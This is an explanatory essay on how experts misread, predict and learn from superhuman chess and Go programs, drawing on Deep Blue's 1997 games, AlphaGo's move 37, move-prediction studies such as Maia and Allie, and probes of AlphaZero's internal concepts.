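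Random choices arise when two moves have the same score. According to *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE*, Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, said the machine would then play whichever move it found first. Its many processors did not always return their answers in the same order, so it might not repeat a game even if its opponent played the same moves. Modern engines behave similarly when they use several processor threads. For this reason, Maharaj and colleagues ran each test five times and averaged the results.

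A program's top-ranked move can change as it searches deeper. It plays the move it ranks first when its time runs out, so a few seconds more or less may produce a different move.

### The rook move in game 1

Kasparov and Deep Blue played their six-game rematch in New York in May 1997. Kasparov had won the previous year's match, and experts expected him to win again. He had White in the first game. By move 44 he had two pawns side by side on f6 and g6, close to promotion, and Deep Blue was losing. It moved a rook from d5 to d1 (44...Rd1), far from the pawns. Kasparov pushed a pawn to g7 and the game was over, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*.

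Hsu explained the move in his book *Behind Deep Blue*. A participant quoted the relevant passages in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a forum discussion in which Hyatt and other chess programmers debated the move. Deep Blue was going to put the rook on f5, with check, which would have prolonged the game, but a bug made it play the instantly losing move instead. The bug, which involved how the program managed its time, had already appeared in a training match, when a smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, gave up a pawn to the grandmaster Larry Christiansen for no apparent reason. Joe Hoane, the team's programmer, fixed it on the night after game 1, more than a month after the team first ran into it.

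Campbell told the same story on the radio in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014). He said Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would hold out as long as possible, then switched to a completely different one at the last second.

The bug became famous through *The Signal and the Noise*, a 2012 book by the statistician Nate Silver, who had interviewed Campbell. In Silver's account, as quoted by Boyd, a presenter at the University of Houston, Kasparov could not explain the rook move and concluded that such counterintuitive play "must be a sign of superior intelligence". This belief shook Kasparov's confidence and affected the rest of the match.

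The evidence differs for each part of this story. The two designers agree that a bug produced the move. The claim that Kasparov's side searched for a deep reason is hearsay, since Campbell says only that he heard they had stayed up that night analysing it. Nate Silver infers that the move affected Kasparov's later play. Campbell suspects something similar, but calls it "my theory" and says that nobody will know unless Kasparov tells them. Kasparov told Foo, through his aide Mig Greengard, that the idea is ridiculous and the move had no effect on him.

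What people saw at the time supports Kasparov's denial, though a losing champion might have reasons to make one. Schaeffer and Plaat say he was exuberant when he answered the audience's questions after game 1, and that Deep Blue's play had exactly matched his expectations. His mood changed only after game 2. Some later accounts merge the two games. Finley, reporting on Nate Silver's book in 2012, blamed the bug for a move that the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan had praised for "defending while ahead". Deep Blue was not ahead at the end of game 1, so Seirawan must have meant a move in game 2, which no bug produced.

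The forum discussion contains better evidence that an expert can mistake this bug for foresight. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, at first dismissed the story of a random move as nonsense. According to another participant, he had analysed the rook move and suggested that it might have been the best Deep Blue could find, which would have required an extremely deep search. He changed his mind when someone quoted Hsu's book. Hyatt had decades of experience with such programs and was under no pressure from an opponent.

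### The bishop move in game 2

The next day Deep Blue had White. By move 36 it had a good position, with equal material. The Independent reported that everyone expected it to play its queen to b6, attacking a bishop and threatening to win pawns. If Black had defended the bishop, White could have taken two pawns. But Black would then have pushed the e5 pawn to e4 and moved the queen to e5 behind it, with both queen and bishop aimed at White's king.

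Deep Blue exchanged a pair of pawns instead (36.axb5 axb5) and then moved its bishop to e4 (37.Be4). The bishop blocked Black's e-pawn and prevented the counterattack. The moves, which the Los Angeles Times (1997) printed in full, led Kasparov to resign after move 45.

Experts were astonished that a machine had played these moves, though they could easily see that the moves were good. According to Greengard, Kasparov believed he knew how computers played and had set a trap they always fell for, using material as bait. After game 3, Kasparov suggested that people might have been making moves for Deep Blue. He said only the top players in the world could find 37.Be4. In an article after the match, he praised the machine for "a very human sense of danger".

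Hyatt quotes the log of Deep Blue's search for move 37, which supports a less dramatic explanation. The following figures assume that the log's scores are in hundredths of a pawn and its times in seconds.

| Depth reached | Time | Preferred move | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 plies | 9 s | Queen to b6 | +0.53 |
| 10 plies | 33 s | Queen to b6 | +0.55 |
| 11 plies | 182 s | Bishop to e4 | +0.37 |

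Up to a search depth of ten plies, Deep Blue's top choice was the greedy queen move that Kasparov expected. At 11 plies that move's score fell to +0.32, because the search had found a better defence for Black. Deep Blue then examined the alternatives and scored the bishop move 0.05 pawns higher. It began a 12-ply search, ran out of time at 199 seconds and played the bishop move. Schaeffer and Plaat give the same reason for the change but say that Deep Blue spent roughly 15 minutes on the move, which doesn't fit the log.

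The move that made Kasparov suspect a grandmaster was secretly helping Deep Blue scored a twentieth of a pawn higher than the next-best move, and only because the search completed an eleventh ply. Campbell recalls that the team had considered making Deep Blue answer every move within five or ten seconds to put Kasparov under pressure. At that speed, it would have moved the queen to b6 instead.

The log is also relevant to the charge that Deep Blue had human help. Hyatt gave the position to Crafty on a later computer. Crafty also preferred the queen move at first, but the move's score dropped after six seconds, and the program chose the bishop move after about half a minute. Campbell says that later programs can replicate practically every move Deep Blue played, given enough time. He thinks Kasparov did not understand well what computers could and could not do.

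Kasparov then misjudged Deep Blue in a different way when he resigned. The next day, analysts found that he could apparently have drawn the final position by perpetual check, an endless series of checks from which White's king could not escape. Deep Blue had allowed this because the line was a few plies too deep for its search. Campbell theorizes that Kasparov might have looked for the draw if he had not assumed that the machine could not make such an error. Greengard agrees that Kasparov gave the computer "the benefit of the doubt", which he would not have given a human opponent, but blames the shock of game 2, not the rook move of game 1. Blay says, without naming an engine, that modern engines evaluate the final position as a win for White. If that is correct, Kasparov did not give up a draw by resigning, although neither he nor the analysts could have known it then.

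### AlphaGo's move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. After each player had placed 18 stones, AlphaGo put its next one in a largely open area on the right side of the board, diagonally below a single white stone.

Go players call this contact a shoulder hit. It is an ordinary move, but this one was surprising because of its distance from the edge. Players number the lines of the board from the edge inwards. Stones on the third line secure territory along the side, and stones on the fourth line build influence towards the centre. Lee's stone was on the fourth line and AlphaGo's was on the fifth. Pushing an opponent along the fourth line normally gives them too much territory, so teachers advise against it. AlphaGo had also left a group of its stones in the lower half of the board, where a person would probably have continued.

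One of the English-language commentators called the move very surprising, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. He had some reason to suspect a transmission error, since a person placed AlphaGo's stones and the commentators worked from a screen. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game about three hours later.

Fan Hui, who had spent the months before the match playing against AlphaGo as the team's adviser, also found the move odd at first. After about ten seconds he saw how the new stone worked with the 18 black stones already on the board, and he began to call the move beautiful. He said he had never seen a human play such a move.

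Blay contrasts the reaction to move 37 with the reaction to Deep Blue's play in game 2. Good players saw at once that a strong human might have chosen Deep Blue's moves, and doubted only that a computer had found them, whereas players doubted that move 37 was good. Opinions differ on the separate question of whether move 37 should be called creative.

### What "one in ten thousand" measures

Fan Hui says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would select move 37. The figure is an estimate of human behaviour by a program that had learned from human games. Google DeepMind's description of the move as having "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used" is less clear, because a reader could easily take it for the probability that AlphaGo would play the move, or even that the move would win.

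AlphaGo's estimate of a 1/10,000 probability that a person would play the move corresponds to log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits of surprise. The board had 361 − 36 = 325 empty points, so someone who knew nothing about Go and gave each point the same probability would have had 8.3 bits of surprise. AlphaGo's estimate therefore made the move about 31 times less likely than if people chose points at random. This suggests that people would avoid the move, as one would expect if their teachers had warned them against it.

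AlphaGo chose its moves by search, and a low probability from its policy network delayed the search of a move but didn't exclude it. If two moves had the same average evaluation, AlphaGo would try one rated at 40% about 4,000 times before it tried one rated at 1 in 10,000 once, because their search bonuses would then be equal (0.40/4,000 = 0.0001). By the time AlphaGo chose move 37, it had examined that move more often than any other, although its estimate of the chance that a human would play it was still 1 in 10,000.

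A move with a probability of 1/10,000 is less remarkable than it sounds when many other moves are just as unlikely. If 200 of the 325 empty points each had that probability, people would play one of them in 2% of such positions. Most of these moves would be blunders, so Move 37 was unusual in being both improbable and good.

### Lee Sedol's move 78

Lee lost the first three games. In game 4, playing white, he wedged a stone between black stones in the middle of the board on move 78. Players named the move "God's Touch", and it helped him get his only win of the match.

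Google DeepMind gives the same estimate of 1 in 10,000 for this move. AlphaGo, too, can apparently fail to anticipate a good move, and the way it searches is a plausible reason. When AlphaGo chose its own move 37, every simulation started from the position on the board, so even an improbable candidate could be tried. An opponent's reply is further down the tree, so only simulations that reach the position before it can try it. If the search had visited that position 2,000 times, and the most likely reply had a probability of 40%, then by the arithmetic above it would not have tried a reply rated at 1 in 10,000, as long as the alternatives looked equally good.

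The policy network had learned from human games which moves to ignore. In game 4 it seems to have ignored one that mattered, as Campbell's censors sometimes do. In game 2, the search ran enough simulations to correct the network.

### Telling a fault from foresight

Hyatt mistook a fault for deep play when he found a reason for the rook move. The commentators on move 37 thought a deep move was a fault, and Deep Blue's designers did the same when they looked for bugs that weren't there. In game 2 of the chess match, Kasparov recognised the depth of the play but attributed it to a person. Nate Silver's view is that Kasparov overestimated the machine, while Fry, in *How Did A Computer Beat A Chess Grandmaster?*, reports the view that he underestimated it.

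A player who mistakes a program's bad move for a deep one stops looking for a way to exploit it, as Kasparov may have done when he resigned. The opposite mistake leads a player to continue with a plan that the program's move has already countered.

A rough calculation shows why the first error is tempting. Suppose that one move in 50 by a strong program is strange but sound, and that one in 1,000 results from a bug. Then a strange move has only about a 5% chance of coming from a bug. Suppose also that half of all buggy moves seem to lose at once, but only one in 20 of the strange, sound ones do. For a move like 44...Rd1, which seems to lose at once, the chance of a bug rises to 33%, but foresight is still twice as likely. At these invented rates, it would have been reasonable for an analyst to look for a deep reason behind the move, even though a bug caused it.

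The analyst would have needed to know the rates to do better. Before the rematch, DeCoste complained in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies* that Deep Blue's team had not widely reported its methods and that very few of its games were public. He wanted the team to generate hundreds or thousands of games with the version that would play the match and give them to Kasparov. The bug that made Deep Blue Junior lose a pawn might well have shown up again in that many games. Kasparov did not know before game 1 that the program sometimes played a random move, although the team did.

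The record of the search is more direct evidence. For the bishop move, it shows that the expected move lost value at 11 plies and the program replaced it with another. For the rook move, if Campbell remembers correctly, it should show that the program had selected a check until the last second, then switched without a score to justify the change. For move 37, the number of visits and the estimated chance of winning would have shown how much higher AlphaGo rated the move than its alternatives. Blay suggested at the time that it might have been one of several moves that were good enough, because AlphaGo was already certain to win. But a log can settle a suspicion of cheating only for someone who trusts the people who kept it, and in 1997 Kasparov suspected those people.

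Repeating the search would have required less trust. An observer could have set up the position again, given the machine different amounts of time, and checked whether it chose the same move. A move that comes from the search should reappear whenever the program searches deeply enough, while a fault in how the program handles time should usually disappear or produce a different move. Deep Blue did not always behave identically, so the observer would have needed several trials.

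A second engine can also help, but only if it is strong enough. When Crafty finds the bishop move on its own, there is no need to suppose that a hidden grandmaster chose it. In 1997 the same test could have misled Kasparov. He wrote weeks after the match that no other program could evaluate the position correctly, and he could have taken their failure as a sign of human intervention when they were only slower.

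Explaining a move after seeing it is much weaker evidence of understanding than predicting it. Fan Hui needed ten seconds to see the purpose of AlphaGo's move 37, but Hyatt found a purpose in a move that had none. An explanation becomes convincing when it also predicts something new, such as what the program will play if one stone is moved. The result of the game doesn't prove much about a single move either, since AlphaGo won three other games of the match without move 37.

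A player can't run any of these tests during a game. Campbell advises players in that situation to assume as little as possible about the program and simply play reasonable moves, because people find it very hard to picture what such a search can find.

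## How well do people predict machine moves when tested?

People remember Kasparov's misjudgement of the bishop move and the commentators' doubts about move 37 because the experts were wrong, so these two single cases don't show how often experts are right. A researcher could measure that by stopping an engine's games at many positions, asking strong players to predict its next move, and counting the correct answers. None of the experiments below did this with chess masters or Go professionals and a superhuman engine. The nearest evidence comes from counts of how often players and engines choose the same move, and from experiments in which people predicted weaker programs in simpler games.

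### How often players and engines choose the same move

In *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection*, Regan (2015) looks for cheats by measuring how often a player's moves match an engine's first choice. A player who secretly copies an engine will match it more often than an honest player of the same strength.

To decide how much agreement is too much, Regan needs a forecast for the honest player. His model takes the engine's values for the legal moves and makes a move less probable the further it falls behind the best one:

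*h*(*pᵢ*) / *h*(*p*₁) = exp(−(*δᵢ*/*s*)*ᶜ*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the player chooses the best move, *pᵢ* is the probability of the *i*-th best, and *δᵢ* is the scaled difference in value between the two moves. The parameters *s* and *c* describe the player's skill, and Regan fits them to games by players of each Elo rating. The simplest form of the function *h*, *h*(*p*) = *p*, fits real games badly but is good enough to show how the model works.

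Suppose a position offers three moves, the second worth 0.1 pawns less than the best and the third 0.3 pawns less, and that *c* = 1. For a player with *s* = 0.1, the three probabilities are in the proportion 1 to 0.37 to 0.05, or 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. A weaker player with *s* = 0.3 is less sensitive to the differences, so the probabilities are 48%, 34% and 18%. Adding up the best move's probability in each position of a tournament gives the expected number of times the player will choose it. If that number is 50 out of 100 moves, chance alone will usually shift the actual count by about five either way, so an arbiter would have reason to question a player who matched 70.

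The example also shows why a percentage alone is hard to interpret, because agreement depends on the positions as much as on the player. If the second-best move had lost a rook, both players would have matched the engine nearly every time.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, counted agreement on a much larger scale, using games from the chess site Lichess. They sorted players into nine groups by rating, from 1100 to just under 2000, and drew 10,000 games from each. They excluded the first ten plies, which many players know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. This left about 500,000 positions in each group.

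Stockfish, limited to search depths of 1 to 15 plies, chose the same move as the human in 33–41% of positions. The best version of Leela Chess Zero reached 46%. Stockfish agreed more with better players, matching 1900-rated players about 5 percentage points more often than 1100-rated ones at 15 plies. Deeper search did not steadily increase agreement, as Stockfish matched 39.1% of the 1900-rated players' moves at one ply, 35.4% at five and 41.1% at fifteen.

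These figures come from amateurs and an older version of Stockfish that used a handcrafted evaluation and was limited to a depth of 15 plies. Masters would presumably agree with an engine more often, since agreement rose with rating throughout the range studied. It is hard to guess how much a modern engine's deeper search would offset this.

### Why agreement is not prediction

The Lichess players were trying to win, and nobody asked them to predict Stockfish's moves. The 41% figure is therefore the score a forecaster would get by always naming the move they would play themselves, which is roughly how a person would apply Dennett's intentional stance to a chess program.

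A forecaster who knows the engine could do better than that. Suppose a player can take a pawn with a knight or a bishop, both captures are equally good, and the player always uses the bishop. If the engine always uses the knight because that move comes first in its list, the two never agree. But once the player notices the engine's habit, they can predict its move every time. High agreement can be equally uninformative, since almost everyone finds the only way to take back a queen.

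Agreement also differs from prediction because it is symmetrical. If a player matches Stockfish in 41% of positions, Stockfish matches the player in 41% too. Prediction need not work equally well in both directions, as Maia shows. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built this program by training a network of Leela's type on 12 million human games for each rating group, to predict the move a person would make instead of the best one. Maia predicted up to 52.9% of the moves of 1900-rated players, about 7 percentage points more than Leela, although Leela plays far better chess. When the researchers let Maia search ahead, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points because it found better moves that the players had missed.

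The researchers also compared the programs with one another on the same positions:

| | Stockfish at 15 plies | Strongest Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Players rated 1900–1999 | 41% | 46% |
| Maia trained on such players | 46% | 63% |
| Stockfish at 11 plies | 69% | 47% |
| Stockfish at 15 plies | – | 47% |

Stockfish and Leela were both much stronger than the people in the test, yet they chose the same move less than half the time. Even a chess master with Stockfish's strength would be wrong in most positions if they predicted Leela's move by naming the best one they could find. This illustrates Yudkowsky's point that a predictor must reproduce the other player's limitations as well as their strength.

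Maia, the network that imitates 1900-rated players, agreed with Leela far more often than the players themselves did. This is probably because Maia picks the move that most such players would choose, which filters out individual mistakes. If so, a vote among good amateurs would match Leela more often than a typical voter would alone. Maia also shares Leela's network design, which may explain some of the agreement.

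Regan mentions a magazine column, "Solitaire Chess", that comes closer to a prediction test. The reader covers the record of a game and guesses each move by one side before uncovering it. In Regan's example, the reader gets six points for the best answer, four for a decent alternative and one for a premature attack, and a total of about 150 would be grandmaster standard. Because of the partial credit, this measures how well the reader plays more than how well they predict. Using an engine's games and giving points only for the move the engine played would provide the missing test of how well people predict machine moves.

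### Asking people what an agent will do next

People have made such predictions about programs in other games, mostly in research on explainable reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a program, usually called an agent, by rewarding it for good results, and self-play is one way to do this. Researchers want to know whether an explanation helps people understand the agent. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes to test this by showing people a situation and an explanation, then asking them to pick the agent's next action from a list. Researchers can also ask them about the agent's final goal or an intermediate one. In chess everyone knows the final goal, so asking about an intermediate one would reveal more. An observer might correctly predict that an engine will attack on the king's side but be wrong about which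 piece it will move next.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a small strategy game because commercial ones allow too many actions. At each decision, an AI agent had to attack one of the four quadrants of a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. The participants were 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken a course in artificial intelligence. Most had played at least ten hours of strategy games.

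Each participant predicted 14 attacks in a row and saw after each one what the agent had done. Some saw nothing else. Others also saw a map of the parts of the scene that most affected the agent's estimates, bars showing the rewards it expected from each action, or both. A random guess would have been right 25% of the time. The share of correct predictions varied widely from one decision to the next, and Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group improved over the 14 predictions.

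At the end, the participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions. The group that had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the group that had seen neither (*p* = 0.005). Eight people, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed a fault in the agent, which predicted penalties for harming its own side when it was attacking enemies. So explanations helped people describe the agent, but 14 rounds of feedback did not visibly help them predict its next action.

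One reason may be that the agent acted differently when it was close to destruction, for example by making an attack it could not survive. Only 15 of the 124 participants mentioned this in their descriptions. Someone who had learned the agent's usual habits would have been wrong at these points. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports similarly uneven results for a program that played Pac-Man. People predicted its behaviour no better with maps of the objects that influenced it than with plain screenshots, but performance varied widely between trials.

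Other experiments have found that explanations do help. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal and colleagues (2019) had people predict the actions of an agent playing StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. They compared two kinds of causal explanation, which trace how an action leads towards the agent's goal, with a list of relevant variables and with no explanation. Prediction scores differed between the four conditions by more than chance would readily produce (*p* = 0.008), which shows that the kind of explanation mattered, but the *p*-value doesn't measure how well people predicted. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later StarCraft II study with 30 participants, used prediction only to make people think about the agent's behaviour, so it adds little on this question.

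The effect was larger in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025). Participants watched an agent, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Explanations from the paper's own method, which uses a language model, raised the odds of a correct prediction by factors of about 4 and 14 compared with two other kinds of explanation, and by about 18 compared with no explanation. For someone who was right 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), a factor of 4 would raise the success rate to 50%, and a factor of 18 to about 82%. The paper found no significant difference between its explanations and ones written by human experts.

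Explanations of this kind can make the test too easy, because if the text mentions the agent's next action, the participant only has to read it. The same problem would arise with a chess engine, since the most natural way to explain its plans is to give its expected line of play, which begins with its next move.

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) reports the test closest to expert prediction. Its eight players had more than seven years' experience of strategy games and, on average, over 1,000 hours of play. The agent played MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game on a 16-by-16 grid, in which each side gathers resources, produces units and tries to destroy the other's. The players saw a position and predicted what would happen a few steps later by choosing from several answers.

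Each player answered different questions under two conditions. In one, they could look back at earlier positions and see how strongly each feature of the position had counted. In the other, they could not look back but had a causal diagram whose arrows showed, for instance, that more long-range units for the agent would mean fewer heavy units for the enemy. All eight answers given with the diagram were correct, compared with four of the eight given without it.

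Half right is a modest score for experienced players in a game with a handful of unit types, but the sample is tiny. If each player gave one answer per condition, as the totals suggest, four players did better with the diagram and none did worse. A result that one-sided, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory. The players were also experts in other strategy games who had just learned the rules of this one, and the questions were more about the course of the game than the agent's exact next action.

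None of these agents is comparable to Stockfish or KataGo. The participants had few options to choose from and could usually follow what the agent was doing, so superhuman calculation can't explain their difficulty in predicting it. People may fail to predict a machine simply because they don't know how it tends to play, even in a game they could play reasonably well themselves.

### Recognising a machine by its moves

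A chess player who can't name an engine's next move may still recognise that an engine is playing. Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, tested this with 24 players, whose average strength corresponded to a Lichess rating of 1564. Each played eight games and met each of four opponents twice:

- a human with a Lichess rating of about 1136
- a Maia model trained to imitate players rated around 1100
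- Stockfish 16 at level 4 of 20, to bring it closer to human strength
- Stockfish 16 at full strength

The games began at move 10 from roughly equal positions, so that opening play could not reveal the opponent's identity. Each side had five minutes. The experimenter entered all the opponents' moves and took ten seconds over each, because an instant reply in a difficult position can reveal an engine. The participants thought aloud and afterwards said whether they believed they had played a person or a machine.

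Participants usually identified full-strength Stockfish correctly as an engine, and often mistook Maia for a human. They called the weakened Stockfish's moves strange relatively often. This fits the Lichess figures, since limiting Stockfish's search weakened it without making it choose the moves weak players choose. Eisma and colleagues conclude that their test measured whether a program can produce human-like mistakes, not how intelligent it is.

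The results show that players have some idea of what a person would do and notice when an opponent departs from it. They can do this without knowing what the engine will play instead. Against full-strength Stockfish, they may not even have needed to judge the moves, because for a player rated 1564, losing badly within 20 moves is already good evidence that the opponent is an engine.

### Programs that predict people

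Researchers have done far more to measure the reverse task, in which programs predict human moves. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, a program that treats a chess game like a sentence and each move like a word. The researchers trained it on 91 million games and tested it on 884,049 positions from fast games on Lichess, again leaving out openings and moves made in a hurry. Allie predicted the human's move in 55.7% of positions. Maia reached 51.6%, even though the researchers used the Maia model nearest to each player's rating. OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5, which was not built to play chess, reached 53.7%.

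Maia-3, from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), has since surpassed Allie on the same positions. *Matilda* (2026) calls it the most accurate current predictor of human moves.

| Program | Human moves named correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Other results don't belong in this table because they come from different tests. *Otter* (2026) reports 55.23%, compared with the 53.25% published for Maia-2 on Maia-2's own test data. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) claims a 25% improvement over Maia for intermediate players, but its method concentrates on the opening, most of which the Maia and Allie tests exclude.

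Six years of work and many millions of games have thus raised the score from about 52% to 57%. The score is limited partly because two players with the same rating may prefer different moves, and a program that names one move for both must be wrong about one of them. Knowing more about the player helps. *Otter* was right in only 47.61% of positions when given only the board, and gained more than 7 percentage points from information about the course of the game and the clock. According to *Matilda*, tuning Maia to one person adds 4 to 5 percentage points, but only if at least 5,000 of that person's games are available.

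There is also a limit to how well a strong engine's moves can be predicted, even though it doesn't get tired or have moods. Monroe and colleagues trained networks to predict the moves that Leela's search selected in self-play. They note that even a perfect predictor would score well below 100%, because Leela's self-play is partly random and many positions have several best moves.

### Forty moves in a row

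A success rate of 55% sounds respectable for a single move, since a random guess among 35 legal moves would be right 3% of the time. Over a game it achieves much less. Suppose that an observer has a 55% chance of naming each of an opponent's moves and that the errors are independent, which means that being right or wrong about one move doesn't change the chance of being right about the next. The observer should expect to name 22 out of 40 moves correctly. But the chance of naming all 40 is

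0.55⁴⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹¹

or about 4 in 100 billion. On average, such an observer would get just over one move right before the first mistake.

Real prediction errors are not independent. An observer may get several moves in a row right or wrong depending on whether they have understood the plan behind them. Moves are also easier to predict during a series of exchanges, when each side has one sensible move at a time, than during a slow manoeuvre, when many moves are sensible. Some opponents and openings suit the observer better than others, so successes also cluster by game.

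Some moves are also easier to predict than others. Allie correctly predicted 55.7% of moves on average, but about 74% of castling moves and about 87% of pawn promotions. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every program they examined predicted people's moves better when the best move was much better than the second best.

How much this changes the result depends on how the easy and hard moves are distributed across games. Suppose the observer has a 90% chance of predicting an easy move and a 20% chance of predicting a hard one, which again averages 55% if there are equally many of each. If every game contains 20 easy and 20 hard moves, the chance of predicting all 40 falls to 0.9²⁰ × 0.2²⁰, or about 1 in 800 trillion, because every game includes 20 hard moves. If instead half of all games contain only easy moves and the other half only hard ones, the chance rises to about 0.7%, almost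 all of it from the easy games. The same 55% average can therefore produce very different records over whole games, and a study would have to report which moves people missed, as well as how many, to distinguish them.

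## Can experts explain the moves and learn from them?

An expert who failed to predict a move may still understand it afterwards. Understanding a move can mean having a plausible explanation for it, for example that Deep Blue's bishop move in game 2 held back a pawn. It can also mean knowing why the program chose it, such as the scores that led Deep Blue's search to prefer that move. And it can mean having learned something from it that helps the expert choose well in new positions.

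A plausible explanation of a move is weak evidence of its real cause, since Hyatt found one for a move that a bug had produced. Even knowing the exact cause may teach a player nothing, because nobody can repeat the engine's search at the board. The hardest test is whether the player can choose well in new positions. Lay people who received explanations of a simple game agent described it better but showed no clear improvement in predicting it, and the same could be true of experts with engines.

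### Perfect moves without reasons

An endgame tablebase shows with certainty which moves are best. A program builds the table by working backwards from checkmate. It marks every position in which one side is checkmated, then every position from which the other side can reach one of these in a single move. Next it marks the positions in which all of the defender's moves lead to a marked position, and it repeats these last two steps until it finds no more. The finished table gives the result of every position and the number of moves needed to reach it. Anyone can therefore give the reason for a tablebase move, for example that it leads from a position won in 31 moves to one won in 30, but that reason doesn't tell a player how to find the next move.

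In the late 1970s, the American grandmaster Walter Browne played the ending of queen against rook against a database built by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. Textbooks treated the ending as a fairly routine win for the queen, and Browne bet that he could win it. He had 50 moves, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The database often defended by moving the rook far from its king, which the textbooks advised against, and Browne failed to win in time. He then studied the database's play and tried again, capturing the rook on his 50th move.

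Browne's win on his second attempt shows that he had learned something he could use. There are up to 64⁴, or about 17 million, ways to place four pieces on the board, so he can't have memorised the table. But he still didn't play as well as the database. No winning position in this ending needs more than 31 moves with perfect play, so he took at least 19 moves too many.

In the 1980s John Roycroft, an expert on composed endgames who had founded *EG*, a journal devoted to them, tried to master the ending of two bishops against a knight. Players had generally considered it a draw until another of Thompson's databases showed that the bishops usually win, although capturing the knight can take 66 moves. Roycroft studied the database's play at length but only partly mastered the ending.

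Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence who worked with Roycroft on this ending, explained such failures by the way programs choose moves. A program can calculate a great deal and store little, as Deep Blue mostly did, or store a great deal and calculate almost nothing, as a tablebase does. People can't follow either method. Reading 17 million positions at one a second would take more than six months without sleep. Michie called the region between these extremes the "human window", where a method has few enough rules for a person to remember and needs little enough calculation for a person to carry out.

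The textbook method for mating with king and queen against king lies inside the window. The player confines the enemy king with the queen, brings up their own king, and makes sure no move gives stalemate. This may take a few more moves than following the tablebase, but a beginner can learn it in an afternoon. Roycroft's difficulties suggest that two bishops against a knight has no method this simple, though someone else might still find one.

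### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

A neural network turns a position into a long series of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer into move probabilities and an estimate of the result. It doesn't store a list of positions or rules, but experts may be able to understand part of what it does if some of the activations correspond to ideas that players already have.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas using probes. A probe is a simple formula that tries to calculate a concept from the activations of one layer:

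*g*(*z*) = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *z*'s are the activations. The researchers chose the weights *w* and the constant *b* to make *g* match the concept as closely as possible on about 100,000 positions from human games, then tested the formula on 30,000 others. The concepts included the parts of Stockfish's old handcrafted evaluation, such as king safety, and 116 others that the researchers programmed themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops. For comparison, they also fitted probes to the bare position and to an untrained network. If a probe does much better on the trained network, training must have made the concept easier to read off.

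McGrath and colleagues detected many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. They used probes, which are simple models that predict a concept from the activity in one layer of the network. The probes usually became more accurate up to about the tenth of the network's 20 layers and then stopped improving or got worse. When the researchers predicted the network's evaluation from only the numbers of pieces on each side, the weights came out close to the piece values that beginners learn. They could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers.

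A successful probe shows that information about a concept is present in a layer, but the network may not use it. The researchers found an example in Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which concerns the combination of pieces each side has. Probes could read the score from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last shared layer, and it contributed almost nothing to the network's evaluation. An expert who explained AlphaZero's moves by piece imbalance would have been citing something the network computed but hardly used.

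The study also compared an expert's account with measurements. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, examined games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he had seen the other results. He thought the earliest version misjudged material, and that later versions improved mainly at handling king safety and attacks. The measurements showed a similar order, with material becoming important to the evaluation before mobility and king safety. This is good evidence that a very strong player can recognise broad changes in how a program plays, but weaker evidence about single moves.

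Some of AlphaZero's preferences may have no explanation that would help a player. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, Black has two main third moves, which many experts consider equally good. The team trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared the policy network's probabilities:

| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
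| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

A grandmaster could give sound reasons for either move. But the same reasons applied in all four runs, so they can't explain why one version strongly favoured the knight move and another the pawn move. The difference came from chance events in training.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

Players explain most moves by what will happen next. For a program with a tree search, such an explanation can be literally true, because the search examined the continuation. This is less clear for a policy network used without a search, which might recognise promising patterns without considering any future move.

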